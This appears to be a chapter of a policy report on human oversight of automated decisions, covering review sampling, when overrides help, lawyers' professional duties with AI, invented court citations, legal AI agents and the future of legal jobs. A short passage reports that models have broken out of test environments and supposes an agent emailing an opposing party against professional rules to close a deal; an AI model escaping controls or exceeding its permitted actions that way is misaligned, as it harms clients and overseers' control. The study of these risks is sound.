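When AI flags likely errors, reviewers may stop checking the cases it doesn't flag. Sampling those cases reduces this risk. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this method for food aid in the United States. It assumed that AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect and that staff correct 80% of those, so only 64% of the detectable errors are fixed. If the AI's detection rate fell to 60%, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone, but 25 would reach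 it if staff also did ordinary reviews of other cases. Real staff might do better or worse than the simulation assumes.

Reviewers who check random samples are much more likely to find common faults than rare ones. If one order in 1,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Sampling also doesn't help an applicant whose file nobody picked, unless the sample reveals a fault that leads the bank to reopen other cases.

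Finally, a company can measure the quality of overrides, since their number alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. A loan officer who reverses 15% of refusals may be correcting mistakes or acting on prejudice, and one who reverses none may have a very good system or may have stopped checking it. To tell which, the bank has to find out how the decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the hiring experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

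However, the bank can see only whether the people it approved repaid, not whether those it refused would have. Researchers likewise cannot see what jailed defendants would have done if released. To learn about refused applicants, the bank could approve a few randomly chosen ones just below the cut-off and follow their loans, accepting some losses. Monitoring can also distort reviews, because reviewers will adjust their decisions to meet any override rate that managers reward.

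### When overrides lower accuracy

If a system makes better decisions than its reviewers, letting them override it may do more harm than good. The figures from *EduPanel* illustrate how. Suppose a bank's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. A loan officer who catches 44% of the errors and doubts 10% of the correct decisions will question 44 wrong decisions and 90 correct ones. If she reverses them all, wrong decisions rise from 100 to 146.

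More generally, keep *p* for the system's error rate and *c* for the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, as in the formula for when a review pays, and let *f* be the share of correct decisions that she reverses. For yes-or-no decisions, her overrides improve accuracy only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*, or equivalently *p* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

With *c* at 44% and *f* at 10%, the threshold is about 18.5%. The same loan officer would improve the decisions of a system that is wrong 25% of the time but worsen those of a system that is wrong 10% of the time. As systems improve, reviewers have to become more selective about what they override to avoid making the results worse.

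This is a strong argument against having people review every decision of an accurate system. It is weaker against review on request, because an applicant who disputes a refusal often has a reason. If 40 of 100 disputed refusals are wrong, the loan officer corrects about 18 of them and wrongly reverses 6 of the 60 correct ones, leaving about 12 fewer errors. With the same skill, she adds more errors than she corrects when she reviews every decision.

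Whether the system is better than people is also an open question in each case. In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, one machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% in simulations, compared with judges' decisions. But a score that American courts use misclassified more defendants than the judges did. A bank should compare its own system with its own staff before deciding which to trust.

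Average accuracy also leaves out the size of the mistakes. A steel buyer who wrongly holds up five routine orders for an hour but stops a mistaken order for ten times the usual quantity has made more mistakes than she prevented, but has still saved the company money. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and, most demanding, working with it so well that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

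Supporters of human review can also argue that applicants have an interest in contesting decisions. But this interest justifies a hearing more clearly than it justifies an unlimited power to override the system, because a reviewer who hears an applicant and then makes a worse decision than the system did may not have helped her.

Unusual cases, like that of the doctor with no local credit history, provide a better reason to let the reviewer change the result. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, studied credit lending and considers human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases. The successful judges likewise used facts that the algorithm lacked. A loan officer who learns that a missed payment belongs to another person with the same name has information that the score does not reflect. If she only thinks that the score gives too much weight to missed payments,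 she is making a general prediction from the same facts, and the system may be better at that.

A bank could allow an override only when the reviewer records a relevant fact that the system lacked or had wrong. This rule would prevent many overrides based on taste or habit, and it would leave a reason that someone else can check. It would not help an applicant whose records are correct but whom the model treats unfairly. Her complaint should go to the people who can change the model, since the same fault probably affects everyone like her.

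## Professional duties as a form of control

Licensed professions such as law, medicine and auditing make an identifiable person answerable for the work, whatever tools that person used. A lawyer who misses a system's error can lose the right to practise, while a loan officer who misses one usually risks a reprimand. Law offers the most public evidence of how well this accountability works with AI, because lawyers' mistakes often end up in published judgments.

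### How a licence works as a control

Suppose the manufacturer asks a solicitor to draft its framework contract with a steel mill. She has an AI model write the first version, which leaves out the 50-tonne limit on each order. Her profession gives her several reasons to notice. She must be competent, so she cannot use not understanding the software as an excuse. She must supervise work she delegates and remains accountable for it. She owes the manufacturer loyalty and confidentiality, and if the contract is litigated, she also owes the court a duty not to mislead it, even if her client wants her to. If she makes a careless mistake, her insurance can pay for the loss. In serious cases she can be suspended or lose her licence.

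Solicitors' firms in England must carry liability insurance of at least £2 million per claim, whereas most American states do not require lawyers to have any. An insurer can charge more to a firm that checks its AI output poorly, which gives the firm a reason to improve its checks before anything goes wrong.

A licence mainly gives professionals motivation, which is not among the four conditions for meaningful control. Exams and training also give them some of the knowledge they need. But a licence does not give them more time. A solicitor with 60 open files may be as hurried as a loan officer with 300 scores to confirm, though the solicitor has a professional duty to turn down work she cannot do properly.

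### What the rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that most states have adapted. In July 2024 it issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies those rules to generative AI:

- Lawyers must understand the tool's abilities and limits reasonably well, and check its output. How much checking they need to do depends on the tool and the task.
- They need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.
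- They must correct any false statement that they have made to a court.
- Managers must set clear policies on AI and train their staff.
- Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend.

The opinion is advisory, and each state's court or bar decides what binds its lawyers. The ABA also thought that lawyers might eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently, so refusing to use it could breach the same duty.

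State bars have mostly taken the same approach. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* takes the view that AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts old ones in a new setting. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a competent lawyer must remove false output and also keep control of strategy and exercise her own judgment.

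English regulators take a similar approach. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) oversees solicitors, who advise clients and run cases. In *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice of 17 August, the SRA reminded solicitors that AI has no legal personality and that they answer for its output. Supervisors may also be in breach if a junior colleague's false citations reach a court without adequate review. The SRA also warned that putting a client's papers into a public AI tool may permanently destroy the papers' legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer secret.

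The Bar Standards Board (2026) published guidance in May on how the existing duties of barristers, who specialise in court work, apply to AI. The judges' own guidance, first issued in December 2023, describes AI as a poor way to find new information that the user cannot verify independently. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, sees no need for new court rules on how lawyers use AI.

### Invented cases as a test

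Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and reference numbers. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a decision exists. If professional duties fail to stop lawyers from citing invented cases, they are unlikely to stop subtler mistakes.

The first famous example was *Mata v Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in New York. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When challenged, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, also written by ChatGPT. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalised them partly because they stood by the cases after being warned.

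In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two English cases that raised the same problem. In one, a homeless man with kidney disease had sued a London council for temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist and misstated the relevant statute. When the council could not find the cases, his legal team dismissed the problem in a letter as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

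The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, though she later said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The High Court concluded that either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, which carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The court nonetheless decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were open questions about her training and supervision. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

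The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done partly with AI. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of these was attributed to the judge handling the claim. The court referred this solicitor to his regulator too.

The court reasoned that a lawyer who uses AI research must check it against authoritative sources, just as she would check the work of a trainee. The duty also applies if somebody else used the AI. Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a costs order to a referral to the police, and the court thought that public criticism alone would rarely be enough.

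The court also avoided making the most junior person a moral crumple zone. It found the paralegal who had sent the letter about cosmetic errors blameless, after emails and notes showed that the barrister had drafted it and the solicitor had approved it. The court said that in future cases it would ask whether the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms had done enough to prevent the misuse of AI.

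### Whether sanctions have reduced the problem

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the story would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called that assumption naive. The High Court concluded in *Ayinde* that publishing guidance was not enough on its own.

The main count of such cases comes from the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It has grown about tenfold in 15 months:

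| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | – |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The earliest figure comes from *AI Hallucination Cases* (Jones, 2025), a mailing list post. The latest comes from the software company Vaquill (2026), which reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases are American.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It generally leaves out allegations alone. It also cannot include fake citations that nobody noticed, or those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge commented on them. It depends partly on readers sending in cases, so it probably covers some countries better than others.

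These figures do not show whether sanctions work. The total can only rise, and the daily average reflects when Charlotin learned of a case, not when somebody filed the document. The number of cases could also grow while lawyers became more careful. If AI-assisted filings rose from 10,000 to 200,000 while the share containing an invented case fell from 2% to 1%, the number of bad filings would still rise from 200 to 2,000. To find out whether sanctions work, a court would have to check a random sample of its filings each year.

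Many of the people responsible are also not subject to professional discipline. A Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) attributes most of this year's errors to people without legal qualifications who represented themselves. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a search of published judgments that found at least 25 cases affected by undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in 2026. In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible.

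But lawyers have not stopped submitting false citations. The same Guardian report concerned a senior crown prosecutor who had cited an invented case. Chambers' *What are the risks of using AI for law firms* reports that Pinsent Masons, a large firm, submitted false references and then used AI to write a letter of explanation, which was also wrong. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026. Sanctions have not eliminated a mistake that takes minutes to prevent, though it might be more common without them.

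Automatic checks might work better than the threat of punishment. A court's filing system could look up every citation and reject any document that cites a case it cannot find. This would also stop people without a law licence from filing fake citations. It would not catch lawyers who misdescribe real cases, which happened repeatedly in the claim against the Qatari bank. Lawyers still need to check the answers they get from specialist research tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which such tools gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time, although newer versions may be more accurate.

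### Agents that handle a whole matter

A lawyer can look up every citation in a ten-page argument, but she cannot read every step of an AI agent that searches thousands of documents, drafts letters and revises a contract overnight. In August 2025, the California Supreme Court asked the state's bar to consider agents. Under the resulting guidance, lawyers must not let an agent give legal advice, decide substantive legal questions, or prepare and file court documents without meaningful supervision. The guidance also requires more oversight for agents with more autonomy, and a lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court.

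The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) explains how an agent could accidentally create obligations for a lawyer. A lawyer tells an agent on her website to turn visitors into clients, and it sends a visitor an engagement letter without consulting her. In Oregon, people become clients if they reasonably believe they are clients. The lawyer might therefore owe duties to someone she has never heard of, and might have to turn down other clients whose interests conflict. The Oregon bar advises lawyers to require their approval for an agent's autonomous actions. In England, the Bar Standards Board recommends "absolute caution" with agents, as Legal Cheek (2026) reported.

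The State Bar of California also makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs". A workable reading is that lawyers must approve whatever leaves the office or commits the client, such as a letter, a filing or a signature, and can supervise the rest by other means. If they had to approve every intermediate note and search, they could not use an agent for a large matter. The National Law Review similarly recommends a defined scope for the agent, a record of its decisions and human approval for anything consequential.

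Those other means have limits. Suppose a lawyer for a company buying the steel manufacturer has an agent summarise the manufacturer's 2,000 contracts. Reading them all herself at 20 minutes each would take 667 hours. She reads 100 at random, which takes 33 hours, and finds no serious error in the summaries. The agent could still plausibly have made serious errors on as many as 3% of the contracts, or about 60. She should therefore read the largest contracts herself and rely on the sample for the rest.

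Partners in law firms have long supervised work they did not fully read, but a trainee can ask the partner about anything odd and has a career to protect. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so the threat of discipline can influence it only through the lawyer who configures and checks it.

In November 2026 three British academics, Tom Sorell, Josh Kelsall and Maria Liakata, wrote about this problem in *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking*, published by Legal Futures. They argue that developers of general AI models have not made obeying rules a priority in training, and ask what it means for legal work that models have broken out of test environments. Their example is Zack Shapiro, an American lawyer who handles company acquisitions and has taught Claude his way of negotiating. The night before one deal was due to close, the buyer's lawyers demanded new terms. Claude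 found within minutes that two of the demands contradicted statements those lawyers had already confirmed.

Shapiro reviews what Claude drafts and says that this saves him the cost of several junior lawyers, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a problem. An AI agent told to close a deal by morning might email the buyer directly, although lawyers generally may not discuss a case with an opponent who has a lawyer. A firm can block such emails with software, but a lawyer still has to read the agent's letters, because a letter can mislead by leaving something out.

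**A client may get no compensation for harm that careful supervision could not have prevented.** The American rules require reasonable efforts from a supervising lawyer, and a negligence claim usually requires carelessness. A careful lawyer whose AI agent causes such harm may therefore have broken no rule and owe the client nothing. The UN model law protects a supplier better, because it normally binds a manufacturer to its agent's orders even if the manufacturer was careful. A law firm could offer its clients similar protection by promising in its contract to pay for its agents' errors.

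### Contracts that no lawyer sees

Professional duties offer no protection when no professional is involved. The purchasing manager could ask a chatbot to draft the contract with the steel mill and sign the result herself. *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* (Nenadic, 2026) describes how ordinary people and small businesses already make contracts without lawyers. They first used printed templates, then online generators that assemble a document from prewritten clauses based on the user's answers. AI tools can now write clauses tailored to each user at little cost.

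Nenadic cites a finding that generators produced 20% of the privacy policies for apps in Google's store, and his own research found that they produced 18% of those on Swiss websites. Privacy policies mainly inform users and are not typical contracts, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often people use generators for sales contracts or leases. Evidence on how people draft contracts with AI is still scarce.

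Platforms also produce contracts between parties without lawyers, on a larger scale. Apple's default licence covers every app in its store unless the developer opts out, and nearly a million apps use it. Lawyers presumably wrote that licence for Apple, but neither the developer nor the user had a lawyer who owed them professional duties.

People often have a good reason to do without a lawyer. The formula for when a review pays for itself also applies to legal advice. If a lawyer charges €600 and has a 2% chance of preventing a costly dispute, her advice is worth paying for only when the dispute would cost more than €30,000. It isn't worth the fee for a single €16,000 steel order, but it could be for a three-year framework contract. Nenadic notes that clients with money still want a law firm's approval for high-stakes deals. A Florida man who used ChatGPT to sell his home also hired a lawyer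 to check the contract.

People without legal training may not know which of their contracts are risky. A self-employed welder may accept unlimited liability for delays because an AI-drafted clause looks standard. Consumers may also face unfair or unenforceable terms that a small shop's chatbot wrote, although they never chose to do without a lawyer.

### Regulating the service

Legislators could extend some professional duties to the companies that sell these tools, for example by licensing the service. The SRA has authorised Garfield AI, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, as its first AI-driven law firm. Named solicitors are accountable for Garfield's work. The system needs the client's approval before each step, and it does not suggest case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents. The SRA's *Agentic AI in legal services* describes a conference on agents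 where a lawyer advised that every such system should have an accountable person with enough information, such as data logs, to do the job.

English law does not reserve the drafting of ordinary commercial contracts for lawyers, so a company can sell a contract generator without a licence. Rules against the unauthorised practice of law are generally broader in the United States, but it is often unclear whether they cover software.

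A legislature could instead make providers liable for defective clauses. A provider that has to pay for a bad clause will test it, and unlike the welder, it can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Existing product law gives the welder little help. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and cover software, but they exclude purely financial losses, which are what a badly drafted contract usually causes. Consumer protection law can at least punish false advertising. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a lawyer's.

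A bar association or consumer body could also certify templates. This works best for fixed text, because a lawyer can read a template once and thousands of people can then use it. The certificate becomes meaningless if an AI model rewrites the clauses for each user. A provider could keep the benefit by using a fixed rule to limit the AI to choosing among approved clauses and filling in names, dates and prices, though users with unusual needs would get less help.

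If nobody knows which of these rules would work, a regulator can run a sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies may offer services that the normal rules forbid. Utah's Supreme Court opened one in 2020 to businesses owned by non-lawyers and to software that gives legal help. Participants report data on their services and complaints, and the court's regulators can stop any participant that harms clients. Complaints are a weak measure of the quality of contract drafting, though, because a customer may not discover a bad clause until a dispute years later. Regulators could learn more by having lawyers grade a random sample of the contracts.

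### Whether the rules protect clients or incomes

Critics object that professional rules also protect lawyers' incomes. A rule that only lawyers may give legal advice keeps out cheaper competitors, and lawyers usually help to write it. Other professions raise the same concern. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, drove non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not automatically exempt from competition law.

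The objection is strongest where people cannot afford a lawyer. In *The Justice Gap* (2022), the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans got too little help or none with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For them, the alternative to an imperfect AI service is often no advice. A regulator that compares the service only with a good lawyer will ban tools that would have left many people better off.

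Lawyers can reply that clients cannot judge legal work for themselves, so a cheap and careless service may drive out a careful one. They can also point to duties that have little to do with income, such as keeping secrets and refusing to act for both sides of a dispute. These arguments support imposing the duties on whoever provides the service, but not requiring the provider to be a lawyer. A company that sells AI-drafted contracts could be required to name a responsible person, carry insurance, keep customers' information confidential, and warn every customer who received a clause it later finds faulty. It can give that warning more easily than a traditional law firm because it has records of exactly who received the clause.

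## Whether professionals will adapt or disappear

Professional duties can restrain automated systems only while there are enough professionals to carry them out. Many lawyers expect to keep their roles because earlier software changed their work without ending it. Steel buyers and loan officers could make the same argument, but most of the evidence comes from law.

### The debate over smart contracts

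In 2016 the Australian Financial Review reported that commercial lawyers were watching the Ethereum blockchain closely because smart contracts might take away their lucrative drafting work. TAG Alliances, a network of professional firms, later recalled several years of similar predictions that lawyers would disappear.

Nick Szabo, who introduced the term "smart contract", has made statements that support both views. In *Get Smart*, the law firm CDAS cites a 2007 blog post in which he described a smart contract as code that "augments or even replaces" the functions of private law, and concludes that he wanted to make lawyers redundant. But at an Ethereum conference in 2015, he said that such programs could replace only "a small fraction" of the armies of lawyers, accountants and investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *Nick Szabo says smart contracts substitute an army of lawyers and accountants*.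 In December 2016, he told an audience in New York that smart contracts mostly complemented lawyers' work and mainly made new kinds of deal possible, according to CoinDesk's *Relax Lawyers, Nick Szabo Says Smart Contracts Won't Kill Jobs* (2016).

He based his reasoning on a distinction between "wet code" and "dry code". Wet code is the law that lawyers practise, which people interpret by analogy and can adapt to new facts. Dry code runs on computers and follows fixed logic. A program can release €16,000 when a weighbridge records 20 tonnes, but it cannot decide whether slightly rusty plate is "of satisfactory quality".

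Practising lawyers added more practical reasons. Gary Ross, a corporate lawyer writing in Above the Law in 2017, pointed out that somebody still has to open the box and check that it contains the right goods. He thought much of a contract, such as its warranties and its rules on mistakes, could not be automated. He thought other terms, such as a promise to cover the other side's losses without limit, could be automated but shouldn't be.

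Some lawyers also predicted new jobs. Hogan Lovells (2016) expected "smart contract" lawyers to mediate between those who understood the deal and those who understood the code. Dewey (2016), in *How the Machine Payable Web Could Innovate Contract Drafting for Lawyers*, described his goal as "a world of legal engineers".

Those who predicted that smart contracts would not end legal work were right, and disputes over failed code have even created some. But this is weak evidence about AI, because Szabo's distinction depended on software being unable to handle "wet code", meaning law and contracts that people interpret. Language models read ordinary contracts and reason by analogy, so today's lawyers need a different argument for why their work will last.

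### The argument in five premises

The modern version of the adaptation argument has five premises:

1. Automation takes over tasks, and a job consists of many tasks.
2. The remaining tasks need human judgement, or a person who answers for the result.
3. Cheaper service raises demand, which creates more of the remaining work.
4. Professionals can learn new work, such as designing contract systems, setting limits for AI agents, auditing results and handling exceptions.
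5. Firms will keep training new experts.

For example, a steel buyer might have an AI agent collect quotations but still decide herself whether a three-year commitment is wise. Comparing mills would take less work, so her company would deal with more of them. She would learn to set the agent's limits and investigate its odd orders, and she would work beside a trainee who would one day take over from her.

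Together, the premises make a strong case, and each has some evidence behind it. But they depend on one another. If the third is false, the company needs fewer buyers even though buying still takes judgement. If the fifth is false, the profession lasts only as long as its current members do.

### What AI does to legal work

Researchers have tested the first two premises by giving legal tasks to people with and without AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, in which law students used GPT-4. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 127 students were given six assignments. They worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons through a problem before answering, or with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. LawNext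 (2025), a legal technology blog, published detailed results from an early version of the second paper.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied the narrower task of checking a creditor's paperwork in debt cases. When the person sued does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must check the paperwork first. Their assistant tests each case against a list of legal requirements and highlights the passages it relies on. They compared how 66 law students checked cases with and without it.

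| Trial | Tool | Effect on time | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Large, consistent savings | Slight and uneven gains |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | o1-preview | 12–28% less on five of six tasks | 10–28% better on four of six tasks |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Vincent AI | 14–37% less on five of six tasks | 8–15% better on four of six tasks |
| Worledge and colleagues | Custom assistant | 25.9% less | 6.0% more accurate |

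The quality gains in the second trial came mostly from clearer and better organised writing, and the evidence that answers were more accurate was mixed. Students using o1-preview submitted 11 invented facts or sources, compared with three for those using Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the only contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement. In the debt cases, the assistant helped most with requirements that take a lot of searching through documents, cutting errors by up to 62%.

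These participants were students, and experienced lawyers might gain less. Choi and colleagues found that where GPT-4 improved the work at all, it helped the least skilled most. But the law firm Ashurst found in its own trial with more than 400 staff that AI halved drafting time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*.

A person did part of the work in each of these trials, which seems to support the first premise. But the researchers designed the trials to give every AI tool to a human user, so the results cannot show whether the work needed one. Comparing AI alone with lawyers alone is a more direct test. In September 2025, LawNext (2025) covered a benchmark in which AI tools matched or beat lawyers at drafting contracts. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the tools took seconds.

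The students in the trials used models from 2023 and 2024 to write single documents faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trials understate what AI can do now. By late 2026 an agent can take on most of a legal matter, including drafting, research and much ordinary legal analysis. The lawyer's remaining work is mainly to check the result, find out facts that nobody has written down, such as whether a mill's owner is about to sell it, and decide what risks the client should take.

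Even interpretation, which is central to Szabo's wet code, is now open to automation. In the American Arbitration Association podcast episode *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, the contract scholar Dave Hoffman describes an experiment he ran with Jonathan Arbel in 2023 and 2024. They gave language models real contracts from court files and asked what the disputed terms meant. The models' answers were close to the judges' decisions. Hoffman recommends that judges use models to check their own reading, and a federal appeals judge has done so in two cases.

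Accountability supports the second premise better than judgement does, because it does not depend on what software cannot do. A legislature can require a named solicitor to answer for a contract however good the model is. But one solicitor can answer for many contracts, as the named solicitors behind an AI-driven law firm already do. Accountability therefore guarantees that some professionals will remain, but possibly only a few.

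The first premise has a similar weakness. Suppose ten lawyers each spend 60% of their time on tasks that AI takes over. AI has not replaced any lawyer's whole job, but four lawyers can now do all the remaining work. The other six keep their jobs only if there is more work to do.

### Whether demand can grow enough

Suppose a law firm reviews 100 contracts a year at ten hours each, or 1,000 hours in total. AI then cuts each review to two hours. For the hours to hold, the firm must review 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 contracts a year, five times as many as before:

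| Contracts reviewed | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | −80% |
| 200 | 400 | −60% |
| 500 | 1,000 | None |
| 800 | 1,600 | +60% |

A firm could double its business and still need less than half as many lawyers for this work.

How far demand grows depends partly on price. At €300 an hour, the fee for a review falls from €3,000 to €600 if the firm passes on the whole saving. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity *e* stays constant, cutting the price to a fifth multiplies the number of reviews by 5<sup>*e*</sup>. If *e* is 1, total hours stay the same. If *e* is 0.5, the number of reviews rises about 2.2 times and total hours fall by 55%.

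The firm might also keep some of the saving. If it charges €1,800, the price has fallen by only 40%, and demand would need an elasticity of about 3.2 to grow fivefold. Keeping more profit on each review therefore makes it harder for the firm to avoid cutting staff.

If a review has a 2% chance of preventing a costly dispute, the lower fee makes it worth buying when the dispute would cost at least €30,000, down from €150,000. The firm's total hours stay the same if its clients have five times as many contracts that risk a dispute above €30,000 as above €150,000. Some clients will, particularly small companies that have never been able to afford a lawyer. But the next improvement could cut a review from two hours to 24 minutes, and the number of reviews would then have to grow fivefold again.

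Clients may also do the extra work themselves. Gilbert + Tobin summarise research predicting that AI will lead companies to bring more routine legal work in-house. The researchers also thought litigation might not get cheaper, because lawyers could use the hours they save to fight harder. This would preserve jobs, but if both sides did it, their clients would pay as much as before for roughly the same result.

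Demand can rise without creating jobs. Worledge and colleagues warn that companies that buy old debts may use AI to file more lawsuits. Courts would then have more cases to check, but a court does not earn more when its caseload grows, so each case gets less time unless the court's budget increases.

Total employment in American law has not fallen so far. The sector, which includes paralegals, judges and assistants as well as lawyers, had 1,237,200 jobs in May 2026, 7.6% more than five years earlier, according to Reuters figures quoted by TaxProf Blog (2026). Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reports that it gained another 2,400 in October and set a new record. But Best Law Firms' *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?* puts the peak before the financial crisis at just under 1.18 million, so the sector has grown by only about 5% since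 2007.

These totals are evidence against the claim that AI is already destroying legal jobs overall. They don't show that cheaper service has raised demand, because a busy year for mergers or new regulations would produce the same totals. They also combine experienced lawyers and beginners, whose prospects have started to differ.

### Whether professionals can learn the new work

Large law firms are creating new roles, but mostly for engineers. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that the American firm Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology posts at its new AI subsidiary, and that Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins and others were competing for similar people. A job created because a lawyer's task disappeared does not help that lawyer if an engineer is hired for it.

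Data on new graduates give little sign of a large new hybrid profession either. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which tracks the careers of American law graduates, counts jobs that favour a law degree but do not require a licence, including much of the work in compliance and contract management. *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) reports that only 5.9% of that class took such jobs, the lowest share since 2002. This is partly because most graduates prefer to practise law when they can, and a record 84.6% found jobs that require a licence. The new roles may also go to people with more experience. SurePoint's *2026 Law School Hiring Report* (2026) found that demand for experienced hires with AI expertise rose by 106% in a year. However, SurePoint sells software and data to law firms, and the percentage does not show how small the starting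 number was.

Lawyers can at least learn to use AI tools. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here’s What We Learned* reports that many participants had a limited grasp of AI's failures, particularly its invented facts and its errors with numbers. Before the course, many thought of AI as a way to summarise or reword text. After practising on realistic documents, a participant at a bank used it to turn a vague client request into a first legal analysis, and then to test her own answer.

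However, designing or auditing a system is harder than using a tool well. To audit the steel manufacturer's purchasing agent, a lawyer would have to choose a sample, estimate an error rate from it and judge which errors matter. Law schools rarely teach the first two skills, but she could learn them in a few months or work with a statistician. The number of these jobs is a harder limit, because a small team can design and audit the system that drafts a whole company's contracts.

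### Who trains the next experts

Large law firms used to fund the training of new graduates by billing clients for the hours the graduates spent on simple research and document review. The firms then promoted the best of them. When software does the simple work in minutes, clients have no reason to pay for those hours, and the firm has to bear the cost of training itself.

Gray and Taylor report that American law firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates from the class of 2025, 7.5% fewer than the year before and the first decrease since 2014. Across all employers, graduates found 7.7% fewer jobs. The employment rate still reached 92.8%, the second highest on record, because the class was 7.0% smaller.

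Much of the decline had causes other than AI. The US government froze hiring in January 2025, and graduate jobs in federal agencies fell by 37%. Large firms also cut back after several years of unusually heavy recruiting. Gray considers it an open question whether their cuts are a temporary correction or a structural change partly driven by generative AI.

Early recruiting makes AI's effect on graduate hiring harder to judge. Large firms hire most graduates from the students who worked for them the summer before graduation, and they choose those students very early. Leipold notes in *NALP*, a commentary on the association's recruiting data, that firms made 56% of their offers for the summer of 2026 before June 2025. Those students will graduate in 2027. The fall in hiring from the class of 2025 therefore mostly reflects decisions firms made in 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker.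 The effect of today's models on graduate jobs will appear mainly in the classes of 2028 and later.

The early signs for those classes are poor. The largest firms' summer intake in 2025 was the smallest since 2012, while the class of 2028 is the largest to enter American law schools in 13 years. Even if AI had no further effect, more graduates would be competing for fewer places.

In May 2026 MinterEllison became the first major Australian law firm to say that AI was reducing its graduate hiring, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that British vacancies for paralegals, who do legal work without being qualified lawyers, have fallen by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing. Vacancies measure new openings, so the number of people working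 as paralegals may have fallen much less. British employers in general also advertised fewer jobs over this period, but a general slump would not by itself explain why paralegal vacancies fell while the number of solicitors grew.

Firms can avoid the cost of training by hiring lawyers whom others have trained. SurePoint found that such lawyers made up 51% of the junior lawyers hired by the 200 highest-earning American firms in 2025, and 62% at midsize firms. This makes sense for each firm, because if it spends €100,000 on training a graduate, a rival can hire her away for €20,000 more a year. But if every firm waits for the others to train people, there will be no trained lawyers to hire. Medicine has the same problem, and the US government deals with it partly by paying hospitals to train new doctors. Bar associations could similarly charge every firm a levy and refund it to those that take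 trainees.

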